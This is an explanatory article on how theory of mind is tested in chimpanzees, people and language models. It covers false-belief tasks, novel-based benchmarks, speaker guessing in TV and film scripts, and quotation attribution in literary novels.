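# Testing theory of mind in language models with novels, scripts and stories

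## Theory of mind and why tests use fiction

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, intentions, desires and emotions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. People use it when they see a neighbour patting his pockets in front of a locked door and conclude that he thinks he has lost his keys. Psychologists have tested apes, children and adults for it since the 1970s. More recently, computer scientists have begun to test language models, mostly by giving them a story and asking about the people in it. Some of these stories are a few sentences long and written only for the test, while others come from novels, films and television.

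The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who studied whether a chimpanzee understands what a person is trying to do. On their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states" to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and assuming them makes it possible to predict what others will do. They asked only whether the chimpanzee made such inferences, not whether its inferences were accurate or complete.

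Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a person in a cage struggling to reach bananas that were, for instance, hanging overhead or lying outside the bars. The trainer then offered her two photographs, one showing an action that would solve the problem, and left the room so that she could not pick up the answer from him. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which a box weighed down with cement blocks stood in the way.

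Premack and Woodruff still had to consider that Sarah might have chosen correctly without thinking about the actor's mind. She could have matched objects in the photograph to objects in the film, but they ruled this out by putting every object into every film. She could also have recognised a familiar sequence of actions and picked the picture that completed it, which the experiment could not rule out. Testers use the word "shortcut" for a cue that yields the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. Much of the later history of these tests, with children and with machines, consists of finding shortcuts and trying to block them.

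### The false-belief task

The best-known attempt to block them is the false-belief task, in which the tester asks what someone will think or do when their belief differs from the facts. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, used the standard version, the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a ball in her box and leaves, and Anne then moves it to her own basket. The tester asks where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back. The correct answer is the box, because Sally believes the ball is still there. A child who only reports where the ball is will say the basket.

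The task is useful because Sally's belief differs from the facts. If nobody had moved the ball, questions about her belief and about the ball's location would have the same answer, and the tester would learn very little from a correct reply. The task also has harder forms. "Where will Sally look?" is a first-order question because it involves attributing one mental state, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is second-order. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, a survey that shares its title with the earlier study, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that most benchmarks now go up to second-order questions and a few go as far as fourth-order.

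Developers make a language model by training a large neural network to predict words in a huge amount of text, and usually then train it on human feedback to follow instructions. Because the model takes in and produces text, a researcher can give it the Sally-Anne story almost unchanged. When van Duijn and colleagues did this in 2023, four of the seven instruction-trained models they tested scored well above children aged seven and eight on the first-order version. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also scored above the children on the second-order version. Other researchers found around the same time that trivial changes to a story could make a model's score collapse. Researchers still dispute whether language models have theory of mind, as *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) notes.

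### Benchmarks and what their scores mean

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it more exactly as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. Here the phenomenon is theory of mind, the task is usually answering questions about a story, and the metric is usually the share of correct answers.

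That share is hard to interpret without two reference points, the chance level and the human baseline. The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. The human baseline is the score that people get on the same items. In *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), twenty graduate students scored 85.4% and the best version of GPT-4 at the time scored 75.3%, which put GPT-4 about 25 points below a perfect score and 10 points below the students. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 32.4% came with a comparison to a human baseline.

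Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A spelling test dictated in a noisy room has less construct validity than the same test in a quiet room, because it partly measures hearing. Scores are no longer good evidence of the ability when noise like this lowers them or shortcuts raise them. In the review, 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered some evidence of construct validity.

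### The trouble with templates

The first theory-of-mind benchmarks for neural networks were large sets of Sally-Anne stories. ToMi, which Le and colleagues released in 2019, is the one researchers still use most often as a reference. A program fills in sentence templates in which characters enter a room, move an object and leave. It then generates questions about where the object is, where it was at the start, where each character thinks it is, and where one character thinks another will look. Le and colleagues had found that a model could exploit regularities in an earlier template-based set, so they balanced the types of story and scattered irrelevant sentences through them, but they still used templates.

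Templates are a problem because a solver can work through them mechanically. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) argues that such stories use a small stock of verbs with fixed meanings, which amount to a procedure for updating the state of the story's world. A solver could keep a table with a row for each character and, whenever an object moves, change the entries only for the characters in the room. Sally's false belief is then an entry that the solver did not update. The paper also reports that when models receive a reliable record of the story world, and so don't have to keep track of it themselves, the remaining gap in belief reasoning is much smaller than the original scores had suggested. Much of the models' poor performance on these benchmarks therefore came from losing track of objects.

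Writing the items by hand helps, but only partly. Chen, Wu and colleagues wrote 2,860 items for ToMBench, taking ideas from posts on Reddit, Zhihu and other platforms. The items cover eight tasks from psychology, while ToMi covered one. But the English stories average only about 67 words, and Chen, Wu and colleagues describe the false-belief stories as "strictly templated". GPT-4 scored lower than the graduate students overall but higher on the false-belief stories, which they attribute to the templates and the many Sally-Anne examples already in circulation.

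### Richer stories for human readers

Psychologists had met a similar difficulty thirty years earlier. Some autistic people passed false-belief tasks, even second-order ones, yet had obvious trouble in everyday social life. One explanation was that they had worked out a strategy specific to the tasks. To test this, Happé (1994) wrote the Strange Stories for *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind*. These are 24 short accounts of everyday situations in which somebody says something that is not literally true. They cover twelve types, including lies, jokes, sarcasm and double bluffs.

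In one story, Helen has waited all year to ask her parents for a rabbit. On Christmas Day she opens a big box and finds a set of encyclopedias. She tells her parents that it is just what she wanted. The experimenter asks whether what Helen said was true, mostly to check that the listener has followed the story, and then asks why she said it. A good answer is that she wanted to spare her parents' feelings. One participant instead replied that the book was all about rabbits.

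Eighteen autistic participants who had passed first-order false-belief tasks gave acceptable explanations for an average of 15.7 of the 24 stories. Non-autistic children with a mean age of about eight and a half averaged 21.0, people with intellectual disabilities 21.4, and a small group of adults 23.7. Even the six autistic participants who did consistently well on second-order tasks averaged only 20.0. The groups were small, and Happé conceded that the adults, several of them university students, were an imperfect comparison. The autistic participants referred to thoughts and feelings about as often as the children did, but more often to the wrong ones, so a scorer who only counted mental-state words would have missed the difference. One autistic participant, for example, explained 15 of the 24 stories by saying that the character was having a joke.

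Happé invented these stories and deliberately made them nearly unambiguous. Dodell-Feder, Lincoln and colleagues (2013), in *Using Fiction to Assess Mental State Understanding*, instead used a published story, Ernest Hemingway's "The End of Something", in which a young man named Nick starts an argument with his girlfriend Marjorie and breaks up with her. They objected that healthy adults got nearly everything right on existing tests, so scores barely differed. They chose Hemingway's story because its prose is easy and the characters' feelings mostly go unstated. Seventy-four adults who had not read the story before answered eight questions about the characters' minds, such as why Nick is afraid to look at Marjorie. A rater gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points.

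The scores varied from person to person, as intended. *Measuring Mindreading*, a 2017 review of tests for adults, suggests that such narratives may have another advantage, since the surrounding context could make it harder to answer without mindreading. It also reports a weakness in the Hemingway task. The internal consistency of its questions, a measure of how far they all track the same thing, was only 0.54 out of a maximum of 1.

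Literary scholars have made the stronger claim that following a story already exercises theory of mind. *Theory of Mind and Experimental Representations of Fictional Consciousness* (Zunshine, 2003) starts from a scene in Virginia Woolf's *Mrs. Dalloway* in which Peter Walsh trembles as he visits Clarissa Dalloway after many years apart. Woolf does not explain the trembling, but readers take it for excitement and not, say, Parkinson's disease. She can rely on them to treat a character's behaviour as a sign of what the character thinks and feels, and would have to explain it only if the cause were an illness. Zunshine argues that readers do this all the time. They credit characters, who are only "flimsy verbal constructions", with minds, and then look for cues to what those characters think and feel.

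If that is right, questions about a novel's characters are a natural way to look for theory of mind in a reader. The argument rests on examples and on the autism research of its day, and Zunshine acknowledged that the exact connection between theory of mind and an interest in fiction was unsettled. The argument is also about people, and a language model might answer the same questions without using theory of mind. Zunshine also pointed out that two readers can agree that Walsh's trembling is emotional and still explain the emotion very differently, which is a difficulty for test builders.

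### Novels for language models

Novels give their characters a past, which template stories lack. Sally and Anne have no history together, and Sally's personality has no bearing on where she will look. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind*, argue that this leaves out most of how people understand one another, which draws on relationships, personality and past experience. Researchers had already tried to add some of this to invented stories. OpenToM, a 2024 benchmark, gives its characters personality traits and intentions, but each story has only two roles, someone who moves an object and someone who observes.

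Zhou and colleagues instead used twenty classic novels to build CharToM-QA, a set of 1,035 questions about the characters. They also tested people, and the same participants did far better on questions about novels they had read than on questions about novels they had not, though everyone saw the relevant passage. So knowing the rest of the book helps readers answer, but this may not be because they infer more about the characters. Someone who has finished a novel may simply remember a later chapter that reveals the motive. *EvolvTrip* (2025) introduced LitCharToM, a second benchmark built on classic novels, and rests on the same idea that readers understand characters better as they learn more about their backgrounds.

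In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object to using classic novels because models may have seen the books in training and remember the answers. They add that CharToM-QA's passages run to more than 2,000 words, so a wrong answer may reflect trouble with long texts rather than with theory of mind. For one of their own tests, they shortened stories that people had posted online to about 93 words each, which removes most of the background that Zhou and colleagues wanted to keep.

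### Three kinds of question

Researchers who test models on fiction ask who is speaking, what is in a character's mind, or what a character could know.

In speaker guessing, researchers replace the characters' names in a script with labels such as P0 and P1, and the model matches each label to a character. In quotation attribution, the corresponding task for novels, the model links each quoted line to the character who says it. Neither task includes questions about mental states. The argument for using speaker guessing to test theory of mind is that a line such as "So you told her after all" belongs to someone who knew there was a secret and wanted it kept, and that a reader who has understood the characters will see who that is. But the model might instead recognize the speaker by a catchphrase.

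Mental-state questions, such as the one about Nick and Marjorie, are more direct. They concern what a character believes, intends, feels or wants at a point in the story. CharToM-QA uses these four categories. Psychologists sometimes use more, and the scheme in the survey by Chen, Jiang and colleagues adds knowledge, perception and non-literal communication. Researchers have studied beliefs by far the most because of the influence of the Sally and Anne test.

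The answer to a question about a knowledge state depends on what a character knows at a given moment rather than what the reader knows. In an example from Yang and colleagues, Mark throws a stick into the trees for his dog, Rufus. The narrator mentions that Rufus, deeper in the brush, has stopped beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. Will he look for Rufus next or call 911? He will look for Rufus, because only the reader knows about the injured person. Guessing between the two options would score 50% on average. On questions of this kind, people with no practice scored 92% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 61%.

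## Guessing the hidden speaker in television and film scripts

A script gives the speaker's name before every line, so a program can make a speaker-guessing test by hiding the names and using them as the answers. Sang, Mou and colleagues (2022) built the benchmark *TVSHOWGUESS* this way from television series. Nobody has to write questions or decide what a character feels, which avoids the disagreements between readers that Zunshine pointed out.

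### How TVShowGuess works

The scripts come from the American series *Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory*, *The Office*, *Frasier* and *Gilmore Girls*. Volunteers had contributed the transcripts to a website called The TV MegaSite. A program split each episode into scenes at markers such as a location ("Howard's car"), the word "Scene" or "Cut", or square brackets. This produced 12,413 scenes. The team used 10,771 to train models and divided the rest about equally between a development set, for checking models while building them, and a final test set.

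The program then hides the names of up to six main characters per series. Transcripts mix first names, surnames and nicknames, so the team first worked out which names belonged to the same person. Within a scene, all of a main character's lines carry the same label. The labels are random, so P0 may be Sheldon in one scene and Penny in the next. Supporting characters keep their names, and any names spoken in the dialogue remain. The model also receives a list of the main characters in the scene and has to choose from it.

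For a label P*x* and a candidate *c* in scene *t*, the model has to estimate this probability:

*P*(P*x* = *c* | masked scene *t*, scenes 1 to *t* − 1)

The vertical bar means "given". The earlier scenes show the real names and only the current scene masks them, so the formula describes someone who has followed the series from the beginning and now reads a new scene without knowing who says what.

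In one example from *The Big Bang Theory*, Leonard and Penny are the candidates in a stairwell scene. P0 tells P1 that he and "the guys" are thinking about investing in Stuart's comic book store and asks whether that is okay. P1 replies, "Why are you asking me?" Neither uses the other's name, so a reader who had never seen the series would have to start by giving each candidate a 50% chance of being P0. In an earlier scene, Leonard and his friends discussed investing in the store. Only Leonard has that memory, so the probability that P0 is Leonard and P1 is Penny rises to nearly 100%.

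Three readers could reach this answer in different ways and get the same score. One might think about what Leonard knows and Penny doesn't. Another might more simply remember that Leonard was in the scene about the store and match the topic to him. A third, who has forgotten that scene, might still guess from "the guys", knowing that Leonard spends his time with a group of male friends.

### What readers need to know

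To find out what the task requires, two of the researchers recorded the kinds of evidence needed to identify 318 characters in 105 scenes from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. They had first developed these categories over three rounds of ten scenes each. Their agreement was good, with Cohen's kappa between 0.76 and 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

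| Evidence | Example | *Friends* | *The Big Bang Theory* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic style | Sheldon uses long, difficult sentences and refers to history | 0.7% | 9.9% |
| Personality | Somebody praises his own voice, as the self-centred Sheldon would | 7.3% | 21.9% |
| Fact | Amy calls somebody "boyfriend", and her boyfriend is Sheldon | 20.5% | 33.1% |
| Memory | Leonard has already discussed investing in the store | 36.4% | 27.2% |
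| Inside the scene, background | Bernadette says she will call Amy, and somebody answers the phone | 33.1% | 12.6% |
| Inside the scene, mention | Another character calls the speaker by name | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Exclusion | One of two speakers must be Monica, so the other is Chandler | 8.6% | 22.5% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some characters required several kinds of evidence. "Memory" is the closest category to a knowledge state because it covers what the character has lived through, rather than everything the audience has seen. "Facts" are mostly relationships. The two kinds of evidence from inside the scene require no knowledge of the characters and are much more common in *Friends*.

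The researchers also recorded history dependence, meaning that a reader can solve a test item only with information from earlier in the story. They found it in 46% of the *Friends* cases and 68% of the *Big Bang Theory* cases. In somewhat more than half of these, the reader needed to know about a particular earlier event, as in the comic store example. In the others, the reader had to infer something that no earlier scene states. In one *Friends* scene, for example, Rachel wonders whether she can have coffee, and P2 assures her that one cup won't affect her milk, explaining that he went through this with Ben and Carol. The series never showed those events, but viewers know that Ben is Ross's son and Carol is his ex-wife, so they can infer that P2 is Ross.

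Sang and colleagues concede that this second group is very subjective, since two annotators may remember different scenes and rely on different evidence. Their counting rules also affect how many identifications count as dependent on history. If a cue inside the scene was enough to identify a character, they did not count the case as dependent on history, even when an earlier event pointed to the same person. If a reader could identify a character only by elimination, and needed history to identify one of the others, they counted both as dependent on it.

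### Scores on TVShowGuess

Random guessing scores about 37%, because many scenes contain only two or three of the main characters. The best model of 2022 scored 75% on the test set. It used Longformer, a language model that can process a long scene at once, and was trained further on labelled scenes from the series.

The human scores were 98.7% on *Friends* and 89.8% on *The Big Bang Theory*, against 77.0% and 63.9% for the same model on the development set. Both human scores come from one annotator and a subset of the scenes. The annotator had not watched the seasons in question, but it is unclear how well they knew the earlier ones. A second annotator, who had seen every episode, reviewed the mistakes and judged most of them unavoidable. In five of the eight scenes with errors, the script did not contain enough information to identify the speakers. In one of these scenes, six friends joke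 about a Soviet plan to breed supersoldiers from gorillas, and then about hippos, koalas and owls, and almost any of the friends could have made several of the jokes. One avoidable mistake was in a scene with Raj and Penny, where a woman invites one of them to dinner "with you and Leonard". That points to Penny, who is engaged to Leonard.

The models received only the masked scene and not the earlier ones, so they were not really solving the problem in the formula. Their only other information about a character was a single list of numbers learned in training. They also predicted each label separately, so they could give two speakers the same name and could not work by elimination. They did about 20% worse on history-dependent cases and worst of all on exclusion. Finding the right earlier scene is hard in itself. When a search model picked three of the twenty preceding scenes, a relevant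 one was among them only 35.5% of the time.

A simpler baseline that saw only a character's own lines from the scene, without the replies or stage directions, still scored 69.7%. The rest of the conversation therefore added only about five points to the best model's score. The human annotators had hardly ever needed linguistic style to identify someone in *Friends*, but a model trained on six or seven thousand of Joey's lines can probably pick up habits of wording and favourite topics that no viewer would notice. If so, much of the 75% came from recognising how characters talk and what they talk about, with little need to work out what they were thinking.

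The amount of training data does not fully explain which characters were easy to identify. In *The Big Bang Theory*, the model identified Sheldon 87% of the time, Amy 42% and Howard only 36%, although Howard had more than twice as many training lines as Amy. Scenes with more main characters were also harder. In *Friends*, accuracy fell from 86.5% with two main characters to 56.7% with six, though the accuracy of random guessing also falls, from 50% to 17%.

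A single line reveals much less about its speaker than all of a character's lines from a scene. In *Speaker Fuzzy Fingerprints*, Ribeiro, Coheur and Carvalho (2025) trained a small language model to name the speaker of one line at a time. Given only the line, the model was right 27.1% of the time on *Friends*, where it had seven options, and 32.3% on *The Big Bang Theory*. When it also had five preceding lines and the names of their speakers, accuracy rose to 70.6% and 67.7%.

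Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to the richer context. But on *Friends* most of the improvement came with the second preceding line, which raised accuracy from 37.4% to 68.1%. Turn-taking would produce the same jump, because when two people are talking, the next speaker is usually whoever spoke two lines ago. When the model was given the preceding lines without their speakers' names, accuracy was only 40.7%. TVShowGuess blocks this shortcut by masking all the main characters in the scene at once. Its labels show which lines share a speaker, but not who that speaker is.

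ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, misidentified all three speakers in a *Big Bang Theory* scene included in *Multi-level Contrastive Learning for Script-based Character Understanding* (2023). In the scene, P0 apologises, P1 answers that they should never have been comparing relationships, and P2 objects, "Why? We won." P1 is Amy, who has very few lines in the scene, so the reader has to identify her through her relationship with Sheldon. This was only one scene, and the researchers picked it because it was difficult.

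### Films the guesser has not seen

A filmgoer usually has a fair idea of the main characters after a few scenes. *Few-Shot Character Understanding in Movies* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models can do the same by having them guess the hidden speakers in film scripts. Its benchmark is called ToM-in-AMC, and the final version, with results for GPT-4, followed in 2024. The researchers call the ability they are testing "meta-learning", which means getting better at learning from a few examples by practising on many similar tasks. Here each film is one task.

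The benchmark contains 1,007 film scripts from an online script archive. The scripts are easy to divide into scenes because every scene opens with a heading that gives the place and whether it is indoors or outdoors. The main characters in each film are the five with the most lines. The first three fifths of each script, with the names left in, serve as background, and the test scenes come from the remaining two fifths. On average, a character appears in fewer than twenty background scenes. Of the films, 807 are for training and the other 200 are for development and testing.

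The options in each scene are the film's main characters, including those who are absent. In one scene from *Ghost Ship*, two people look through a window at a crewmate named Greer, who has gone mad, and say that he killed Dodge. Greer and Dodge are two of the four options. A careful reader can eliminate them but must still decide which speaker is Epps and which is Murphy. One of the human raters got this scene wrong. Random guessing scores 22% on the development films, and always choosing the most frequent character scores 35%.

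Two raters read scenes from eleven films they had not seen, including *Aliens*, *King Kong* and *Tomorrow Never Dies*, and identified 88.0% of 569 masked speakers. With the researchers' best method, GPT-4 scored 68.2% on the same films and 66.9% on a sample from the test set. The researchers replaced the characters' names for GPT-4 because it was already familiar with many of the films. The best system without a large language model, a network trained on 807 films, scored 59.4% on the development films.

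As with TVShowGuess, the raters could not have got everything right. In a scene from *South Park*, a boy called the Mole tells Stan and Kyle to stand watch and to make a sound like a dying giraffe if a guard comes. Kyle asks what a dying giraffe sounds like, but the line could just as well have been Stan's.

Results also varied widely between films, which the averages don't show. On *Last Tango in Paris*, the only romance, GPT-4 scored 94.7% and the raters 84.0%, though on only 25 masked speakers. On the *Jurassic Park* sequel, the only science-fiction entry, GPT-4 scored 47.8% and the raters 88.3%. With one or two films per genre, these results are better evidence about the particular films than about romance or science fiction.

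The raters judged that 311 of the 335 scenes (93%) required information from earlier in the film. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that there is no significant shortcut around understanding the characters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who has never seen the film needs earlier scenes just to learn who the listed characters are. Earlier scenes can also supply shortcuts, for example by showing that one character is nearly always on the ship's bridge. The 93% is also not comparable with the 46% and 68% for the television series, which count characters instead of scenes and come from annotators who were describing familiar casts.

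### Describing the characters before guessing

GPT-4 scored 68.2% using ToMPro ("theory-of-mind prompting"), a two-stage method that has the model write an assessment of the characters before it guesses.

In the first stage, GPT-4 reads the scenes in order, with the speakers labelled, and keeps notes on each character's personality, emotions, beliefs, desires and intentions. For each scene, one prompt asks GPT-4 to describe a character's current emotions, beliefs, desires and intentions afresh. Another prompt supplies the existing notes on personality and asks GPT-4 to revise them in light of the new scene, but not to change them lightly. The researchers treated personality differently because it is stable and comes out gradually. They also had GPT-4 describe everyone in a scene together, because personalities written separately tended to sound alike.

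In the second stage, GPT-4 receives a masked scene and a list of candidates, along with the notes it wrote on each one. It does not get the earlier scenes again, so it has to recognise the characters from these notes. Yu and colleagues hoped this would make shortcuts harder to use and show which parts of theory of mind the task requires.

The alternative was to show GPT-4 twenty scenes from the same film with the correct answers and then ask about a new one. This scored 67.8%, practically the same as ToMPro's 68.2%, even though the twenty scenes came only from the first three fifths of the film, while ToMPro kept updating its notes through the later part. When the researchers stopped updating the notes after the first three fifths, ToMPro's score fell to 61.8%, below the 63.8% that GPT-4 scored with only ten example scenes. These results offer little evidence that describing characters' minds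 helped GPT-4, and knowing what had just happened in the story helped it more.

The researchers ran an ablation, leaving out parts of the notes and comparing the scores to see what each part contributed. All five headings helped, with desires and intentions mattering most and emotions least. This is plausible, since film characters usually speak because they want something.

The researchers' reading of the notes makes the result harder to interpret. GPT-4 was best at describing emotions, the least useful heading, and worst at describing desires, one of the two most useful. A character's desires often become clear only over several scenes, but the prompt for desires covered one scene at a time. The notes also tended to mention the events GPT-4 had based its conclusions on, so a paragraph headed "desires" might have helped because it recorded what the character had recently done. When people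 checked 280 of the descriptions, they could tell which heading a description belonged under 94% of the time, but GPT-4's descriptions of desires and intentions were often similar.

Some of GPT-4's notes were true but useless. In a scene from *The Avengers*, the Hulk wakes up naked in a pile of rubble, and a security guard asks him whether he is an alien. He says no, and GPT-4 listed among his beliefs that he is not an alien.

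Other notes were wrong, and the errors carried over into later scenes. In *The Matrix*, Tank is a crew member and technical expert, but GPT-4's notes described him as a leader and left out his expertise. In a later scene, P1 explains how the enemy is breaking into a captive's mind, compares it to cracking a computer, and types commands into a console. Anyone following the film would easily recognize Tank, but nothing in GPT-4's notes suggested him, and it got all three speakers in the scene wrong.

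### Shortcuts in scripts, and how people guess

Yu and colleagues admit that shortcuts remain. For example, scene headings give the location, and some characters are much more likely than others to appear there. A model that has learned these patterns can do better than chance without reading any dialogue.

Gender can also reveal the speaker. Most main characters in these films are men, so a single "she" in the stage directions can be enough to identify the only woman. The researchers say that the female characters "can always be correctly identified" without earlier scenes. Replacing names does not prevent this, because the replacements keep each character's gender. The researchers suggest choosing a smaller set of films with balanced casts in future.

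The number of speakers also affects accuracy. The researchers say that clues from place and gender are sometimes enough to identify the speaker when a scene has only one or two people. With example scenes, GPT-4 scored 72.0% when there were fewer than three speakers and 57.7% when there were more. ToMPro's score fell less, from 70.3% to 62.9%, and the raters' fell least, from 89.5% to 84.2%. The researchers conclude that ToMPro relies less on shortcuts. They may be right, but larger scenes also leave fewer lines per speaker and make the conversation harder to follow, so a method might lose accuracy in them without having used shortcuts. ToMPro also did better in scenes with four speakers (71.9%) than in scenes with two (67.4%), which suggests that the samples were too small for fine comparisons.

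To save effort, the raters first assigned each new character to a rough archetype, such as hero or villain. If that was not enough, for example because two characters fitted the same archetype, they thought of similar characters from films they had seen. One rater compared James Bond in *Tomorrow Never Dies* to Ethan Hunt from *Mission: Impossible*. In *Ghost Ship*, a rater guessed that the masked character who saw a phantom girl was the heroine, Epps. The rater was thinking of the boys in *The Shining* and *The Sixth Sense*, who see things nobody else can.

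Yu and colleagues think people come to understand strangers quickly in this way, and they set out to measure that ability. It works well when a rater uses Ethan Hunt to predict how a secret agent will think and behave. The guess about Epps instead relies on a convention of horror films, that the person who sees the ghost is usually the main character, and the rater did not need any idea of what Epps believed or wanted. If a language model had made the same guess for the same reason, the researchers might well have called it a shortcut. The human score of 88% therefore reflects some knowledge of films as well as theory of mind.

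### Newer models

Few scores for recent models on these two benchmarks have been published. Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, gave the TVShowGuess task to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek V3, but they did so to study whether the models remembered the scripts, and found signs that they did. The gaps of 20 points or more between people and models come from tests of 2022 and 2023 systems, so they don't show how large the gap is now.

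The closest newer test is *PersonaEval*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They wanted to know whether language models can judge how well another model plays a character, and reasoned that a judge should at least be able to recognise who is speaking. Each item has two turns of dialogue. The model is told who speaks first and has to choose the second speaker from four candidates, with a description of each. The wrong candidates are the characters whose descriptions are most similar to the right one's. Most of the dialogue comes from novels, but 1,658 items come from Chinese screenplays.

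On the screenplays, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.3% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 56.3%, better than nearly all the other models. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4o scored 28.3%, barely above the chance level of 25%. Two ByteDance models with additional training on role-play did worse than the versions without it.

A published example from a Harry Potter novel shows the kind of inference the task can require. Hermione has just complained about having to repeat herself, and the next speaker quotes something "Mr. Weasley" said at the World Cup. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave Ron Weasley a probability of 85%, partly because he would naturally quote his father. But the speaker is Harry, and the clue is the name "Mr. Weasley," since Ron would call his father Dad.

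These scores are low partly because Zhou and colleagues removed easy items. They had another model, Qwen-max, try the items first and discarded those where it gave the right answer a probability above 50%. They also removed very short replies. The remaining items are hard, especially for models similar to Qwen-max, so a score of 60% does not mean that Gemini would misidentify four speakers in ten in an ordinary screenplay.

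The human comparison has a similar problem. Twenty students averaged 90.8%, but on only 50 items, which the researchers took from those that DeepSeek-R1 got confidently wrong. They call this a conservative choice, since people might have done even better on an ordinary sample. The result does show that people can solve most of these items, but choosing items because a model failed on them guarantees that the model will look bad beside people. Only three of the 50 items came from screenplays, so there is hardly any human baseline for that part of the test.

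Computers can name the speakers in a television series much more reliably when they can hear and see them as well as read the dialogue. In *Reasoning LLM Improves Speaker Recognition in Long-form TV Dramas*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) combined voices, pictures and dialogue from thirteen series, including *Friends*, and reached 87.8% accuracy on the eleven used for testing. Most of that accuracy came from the voices. Without voice comparison, it fell below the 85.5% achieved by a simpler system with no reasoning model. Relationships between characters helped a little, mainly with very short lines such as "Mom".

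Li and colleagues also measured how much knowing who is speaking matters. They gave a model clips from the series and asked it more than 18,000 questions about the plot. The model answered 21.6% correctly when the transcript had no speakers' names and 80.8% when it had the correct names.

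## Naming the speaker in novels

In a script, the speaker's name appears before every line, but the narrator of a novel sometimes leaves the reader to work out who is speaking. Literary scholars want programs that can identify the speaker of each quotation, a task called quotation attribution, so that they can study thousands of books, for example to see which characters talk to each other.

English prose marks speakers in three ways, by name, by description, or only by the order of turns. This exchange uses each in turn: "Did you post my letter?" said Emma. "I forgot," her brother answered. "You forgot yesterday as well."

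- **A named tag.** "Said Emma" gives the name, so the reader only has to know whose name it is. Even this can go wrong. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, "Miss Woodhouse" is Emma and "Mr. Woodhouse" is her father. Vishnubhotla, Rudzicz and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Automatic Quotation Attribution in Literary Novels*, found that programs for grouping a character's names most often failed by merging people who share a surname.
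- **A pronoun or description.** "Her brother answered" does not name anyone. The reader has to work out whose brother this is and what he is called, which linguists call reference resolution.
- **No tag.** Nothing outside the quotation marks shows who says the last line. But two people are talking and they usually take turns, so it must be Emma.

Identifying a speaker from a dialogue tag can also take several inferences. In the first line of dialogue in *Pride and Prejudice*, "his lady" speaks to "my dear Mr. Bennet". Vishnubhotla, Hammond and Hirst (2022) point out in *The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus* that the reader has to infer that "his" refers to Mr. Bennet, that his lady is his wife, and therefore that she is Mrs. Bennet, whose name first appears in chapter 2.

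### The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus

Most recent work on the task uses the corpus from that paper. It consists of English-language classics, plus one Dostoevsky translation, in which literature students labelled every quotation. Two students labelled each novel separately, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. For each quotation, they recorded who speaks, who is addressed, the wording of any tag, and any characters mentioned. They also listed each character's various names and used a special label for speakers they couldn't identify from the context.

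The addressee label involves the characters' minds, because the guidelines define an addressee as anyone "whom the speaker seems to believe can hear them". But the accuracy scores below measure only whether a system named the right speaker.

About 37% of the quotations have no tag, 33% have a tag that names the speaker, and 29% have a tag that uses a pronoun or description. The mix varies widely between books. Tags name the speaker for 84% of the quotations in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 12% of those in *The Gambler*, so a system's score depends heavily on which novels are in the test.

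Papers also give different sizes for the corpus. The original version has 22 novels and 35,978 quotations. Six more novels were added in 2023, and *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2024) gives a total of 37,131 quotations for all 28. That would leave only about 1,150 for the six additions, which seems too few when they include *Oliver Twist* and *Mansfield Park*, so the two totals were probably counted differently. *GraphLit* (Michel, Epure and colleagues, 2026) leaves out *Howards End* and describes 27 novels with around 40,000 quotations. The results below are for the original 22 novels unless otherwise noted.

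### From rules to joint scoring

Early programs used hand-written rules. A well-known system that Muzny and colleagues published in 2017 first looks for a speech verb next to a name or pronoun. If there is none, it tries weaker clues, such as whether the previous speaker addressed somebody by name. In an unbroken run of dialogue, it can also assign a line to whoever spoke two lines earlier. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested the system on their corpus, it correctly identified the speaker of 96% of quotations with a named tag, 48% of those with a pronoun or description, and 41% of those with no tag.

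Many of the errors came from the program that matched pronouns to characters, and others came from the rules. In *The Age of Innocence*, Newland Archer asks his son, "Your mother?", and the son answers, "Yes the day before she died." The system treated "your mother" as a form of address and attributed the reply to the dead woman.

*Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) describes the most accurate system so far. An existing program, BookNLP, first finds every "mention" (a name, pronoun or description that refers to a person) and groups the mentions that refer to the same character. An encoder then processes the novel in overlapping stretches of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). This type of language model doesn't write text but turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context.

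The system represents each quotation by the numbers for its first and last tokens, and does the same for each mention. A small network compares every quotation *q* with every mention *m* in the stretch and gives the pair a score *s*(*q*, *m*). The mention with the highest score decides the speaker. Training increases the following quantity for each quotation:

*P*(*q*) = [sum of e^*s*(*q*, *m*) over mentions of the true speaker] ÷ [sum of e^*s*(*q*, *m*) over all mentions]

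*P*(*q*) is the share of the total that goes to the right character. Training minimises −log *P*(*q*), averaged over all the quotations in the stretch. Any mention of the speaker counts as correct, so for a line tagged "she said", the system can choose a nearby "Emma" instead of "she".

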